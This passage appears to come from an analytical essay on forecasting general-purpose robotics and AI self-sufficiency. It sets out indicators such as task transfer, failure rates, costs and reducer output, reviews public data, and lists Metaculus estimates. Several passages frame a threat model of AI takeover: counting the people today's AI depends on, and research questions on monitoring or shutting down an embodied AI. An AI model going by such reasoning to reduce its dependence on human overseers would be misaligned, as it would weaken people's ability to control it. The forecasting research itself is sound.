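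Humanoid shipments have recently doubled about every five or six months, which favours the fast view if Lee's test is taken literally. But Lee had in mind cheap, reliable machines that could do most tasks, and many of the new humanoids entertain visitors or sit in research laboratories. Investment is even weaker evidence. State of AI, an annual review of the industry, predicted that funding for humanoids would cool, but one company's valuation then rose fifteenfold in nineteen months. The review later concluded that financing "can precede evidence by years".

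### Eight indicators

Cotra and Lee give no figures for most of what they would watch, so the predictions below are rough guesses at what each view implies. People who hold those views might want to change the predictions.

| What to measure | Fast view, about 2028 | Slow view, about 2028 | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer: success at unseen tasks in new places, without extensive retraining | Over 80% on short tasks | Under 50%, despite much more data | The "new" tasks may closely resemble the training tasks |
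| Working hours between failures that need a person | Hundreds on common factory jobs | A few, except on the simplest jobs | Remote helpers may fix problems that nobody counts |
| Success of the same robot under teleoperation and under AI control | Operators can do most manual jobs, and AI nearly matches them | Operators fail at many jobs too | Operators may fail because they can't see or feel enough |
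| Hours of robot data per new task at 99% reliability | A few minutes' worth | Hours for easy tasks, while delicate ones never reach 99% | Developers choose which tasks to report |
| Cost of an hour of human-equivalent work | Under $5 | More than a local worker's wage | Makers may sell at a loss to win customers or collect data |
| Repeat purchases for productive use | Most sales go to firms that already use the robots | Most trials end without a large second order | Subsidies and orders from investors can look like demand |
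| World output of planetary reducers | Over 10 million a year | About 6 million a year | Other machines use them, and new robot designs may need fewer |
| Human hours per robot built, including suppliers' hours | Falling at suppliers as well as in final assembly | Falling mainly in final assembly | Large factories need fewer hours per robot even without robot workers |

Comparing teleoperation with AI control is the most direct test of whether a robot is limited by its hardware or its AI. If a human operator succeeds 90% of the time and the AI 40%, better AI could close most of the gap. Butter-Bench found a gap of about that size, but its robot had no arms. If both succeed only 20% of the time, the cause could be the robot's hand or the operator's poor view. Researchers could separate these by having a person do the task with the robot's gripper in hand, as Xiaomi did to collect training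 data. If the person succeeds this way but not through the robot, the gripper is good enough, and the problem is in the arm, the cameras or the controls.

Hours between failures depend on what counts as a failure. Rivière and Denain describe a robot from the company DYNA Robotics that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. It ran for at least a day between interventions but failed to fold a napkin properly about every five hours. In three months of commercial work, DYNA's robot folded over 200,000 towels, and 99% passed inspection, so about 2,000 failed. Another company, Loki Robotics, says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts for more than six months, with operators taking over in many unusual situations. Without a count of those occasions, readers can infer little about the robots' autonomy from the length of their shifts.

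Proving that failures are rare also takes a long time. If failures happen at random with an average of 1,000 hours between them, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 hours is e^−3, or about 5%. A company would need about 3,000 hours without a failure to be reasonably confident that its robots average more than 1,000 hours between failures. A hundred robots could finish that test in 30 hours, which would be good evidence about the software, but finding a motor that wears out after a month requires running the same robots for months.

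A fall in human labour per robot is the most direct sign that robots have started to build robots, but factories can also save labour by growing. Denain and Rivière report that Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab. If each works 2,000 hours a year and the factory makes 6,000 to 10,000 humanoids a year, each robot takes 100 to 170 hours of labour. Their estimate for an industry that makes 10 million a year, based partly on car and battery plants, comes to 8 to 24 hours per robot. A fall from 100 hours to 20 would therefore not be evidence that robots were doing the work. It would be better evidence if labour also fell at the companies that cut the gears and cast the metal while those companies stayed the same size.

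Reducer output is useful mainly as an early sign of how many robots companies expect to build. Denain and Rivière consider a doubling by 2028 a reasonable minimum, the source of the slow view's 6 million. A much larger increase would show that suppliers expected a boom, but they could be wrong.

### What is public now

Market researchers already publish counts of humanoid shipments, though these differ by a factor of two. Many robot makers publish prices. Independent benchmarks give some evidence about transfer, which Rivière and Denain say robot developers rarely measure. A few companies have published how their models improve with more data, usually on tasks they chose themselves. Denain and Rivière give only a single estimate for reducers, and they warn that public data on parts manufacturing is scarce.

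Robot makers and their customers presumably know how often their machines break down, what repairs cost and which customers reorder, but they publish these figures only occasionally. Nobody appears to publish regular comparisons of teleoperation and AI control across a wide range of jobs, or the human hours that go into each robot along the whole supply chain.

Researchers may favour benchmarks partly because they find them easier to design. In late 2023 Cotra asked for two kinds of funding proposals: realistic tests of AI agents, and other evidence such as surveys and randomised trials. She told 80,000 Hours that the second kind attracted much less interest. She would like to see measurements of real output in places that have adopted AI most fully, such as a solar panel factory that now makes panels faster. A company could run a trial with robots by choosing at random which production lines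 get them first, then comparing the lines' output, breakdowns and staff hours.

### How many people AI depends on

Cotra also wants someone to map everything that keeps today's AI running and count the people whose deaths would disrupt it. She guesses the number is in the tens of millions. She would repeat the count over time, because the risk of an AI takeover depends partly on whether the number is a million, 100,000 or 1,000. A first step would be to find out how much of the physical work machines already do at TSMC and in power generation.

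Builders are a small part of the total. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that data centres need electricians, pipefitters, welders, and heating and cooling technicians. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, a North American union, hopes to bring more than 100,000 electricians into the trade.

The count depends heavily on the method. Suppose a copper mine has 100 workers and 1% of its copper goes into data centres and power lines for AI. Dividing the workers by share of output assigns one worker to AI, and Binder's input-output tables could supply such shares for the whole economy. But one person probably couldn't run the mine even if it produced only that 1%, and the smallest workable crew might be 20. The first method measures how much labour AI uses now, while counting the smallest workable crew is closer to what Cotra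 wants to know.

Some of those workers may also be replaceable already. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects a confusing period when robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs, and nobody is sure how much AI needs them. The surest way to find out is to remove the people and see how much output falls, which is how she defines her stages of adequacy, parity and supremacy. Planned Obsolescence applies these stages both to AI research and to the production of AI, including chips, factories and power stations. She warns that AI could reach adequacy in research without anyone noticing, because no company would hand over the work when AI could only just do it. The same is presumably true of factories, so somebody would have to run a deliberate test, such as keeping people off one production line for a week. A week would still be too short to show whether the machines could repair themselves.

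If the count starts at 30 million, it has to halve about every eight months to reach 1,000 in ten years. But slower progress at first wouldn't rule out Cotra's forecast, since she expects general-purpose robots to take over many of the harder tasks at around the same time. On either view, the total could rise for several years as companies hire people to build more data centres. Human hours per chip or per megawatt would be a better early sign, because they could fall while the total was still growing.

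### Questions for researchers

Some of these gaps appear in the research agenda in Coefficient Giving's note, which has four parts.

Coefficient Giving's questions about what drives progress cover computing power, data, algorithms and supply chains. It asks how much computing power simulation might use, whether companies need large numbers of robots to collect data, and whether the company with the most customers would therefore improve fastest. It also asks where robot parts come from and who makes the machines that produce them.

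The questions about the shape of progress are the most relevant to timelines. One is how much progress with self-driving cars, military drones, industrial robots or humanoids carries over to the others. If a lot does, Waymo's experience is good evidence about factory robots, and a breakthrough with one kind of robot should shorten forecasts for all of them. If little does, people have to forecast each kind separately. Other questions are how general robot foundation models will be, whether advances in AI could cause a sudden jump in robotics, and why leading AI companies have been slow to work on robots.

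A third set of questions, about danger, includes when robots could operate at scale without human maintenance, what a robot army would require, whether terrorists could use robots, and how people would monitor or shut down an AI that has a body. The last set covers which countries lead, whether different countries could lead in robotics and in AI software, and whether any essential part comes from a single supplier. Most of the questions in these two sets matter more for policy than for dates. The exceptions are the maintenance question, which is close to Cotra's count, and the supplier question, since a rare part could delay everyone.

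Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) suggests that researchers choose a specific technology, state their assumptions about AI, such as the number of AI workers and the machines they control, and estimate how long the technology would take to develop. Epoch AI says almost nobody does this. The only public example it could think of was Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which could double within weeks in an economy with abundant robot labour.

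Cotra's $100 million hand would be a good subject for an estimate. Researchers could assume a million AI engineers as good as the best human engineers, working with ordinary workshops, and estimate how long they would need to make a hand that survives a year of factory work. If Brooks and Binder both made the estimate, they could see whether they disagreed about the number of redesigns, the length of each test, or the need for unknown materials.

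### What forecasters expect

Epoch AI launched a series of robotics questions with Metaculus alongside Denain and Rivière's study. The Metaculus page *Questions by exmateriae*, which collects questions from one of the site's forecasters, listed these estimates in early December 2026.

| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When will general-purpose robots first put up a small house without human help? | August 2032 | 16 |
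| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| What share of high-precision reducers will Chinese manufacturers ship by the end of 2030? | 67.3% | 11 |
| How many criteria for the wide spread of robots in US homes will be met before 2033? | 3.77 | 18 |
| How many robotics companies will be worth over $100 billion before 2032? | 4.49 | 15 |
| What is the most deliveries drones will make in any year before 2031? | 500 million | 12 |
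| Will a military deploy at least 5,000 four-legged robots in a conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
| Will Russia or Ukraine deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in one year before 2031? | 25.1% | 53 |

Few people answered most of these questions, so a handful of new forecasters could change the estimates. The question about building a house is the most informative for timelines, because the task takes many different skills outside a factory. If a robot built a house in 2032 and Lee's 10 to 20 years for scaling up started then, capable robots would become widespread between 2042 and 2052, long before his median date of about 2076 for self-sufficient AI. He could reply that a robot can build one house without being durable or easy to repair.

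The $500 billion project would be much weaker evidence. A government might launch one because it feared a rival, even if the robots were poor. If the project were 85% likely on the fast view and 70% likely on the slow view, seeing it would raise someone's confidence in the fast view from 50% to only 55%.

Estimates for other tasks are older. In June, the estimate in Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030. That task includes connecting cables inside a cramped case. When Rivière and Denain graded cable connection in February, robots could do it only at easily reached ports. As of October 2025, an estimate in Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) for a reliable general household robot was August 2032, with a range from 2029 to 2038. On the same page, forecasters didn't expect a robot that could safely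 change a baby's nappy until July 2041. They evidently thought a robot could count as general without being able to do some of the most delicate household work.

The clearest recent change is in Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*, which covers robots that cost less than $20,000 and learn new tasks from video. The estimate rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. The October figure appeared beside Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), where the estimate was 3.47 million sales for domestic tasks before 2031. Some humanoids already cost less than $20,000, so the uncertain part is whether they can learn from video, and a robot could do that without being reliable.

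None of these estimates shows how much a result would change anyone's forecast of transformative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Experts on AI Panel is better suited to finding out. Cotra, who helped fund it, told 80,000 Hours that it asks 100 or 200 AI experts, economists and skilled forecasters for detailed short-term predictions. She thinks the most flexible approach may be to have people explain how such predictions connect to their longer-term views, then check who was right. The panel could ask each member for two dates for self-sufficient AI, one assuming that robots succeed at 80% of unseen tasks by 2028 and the other assuming 40%. If the two dates were only a year apart, transfer would matter little to that person's forecast, and the panel could ask the same question about durability or cost.
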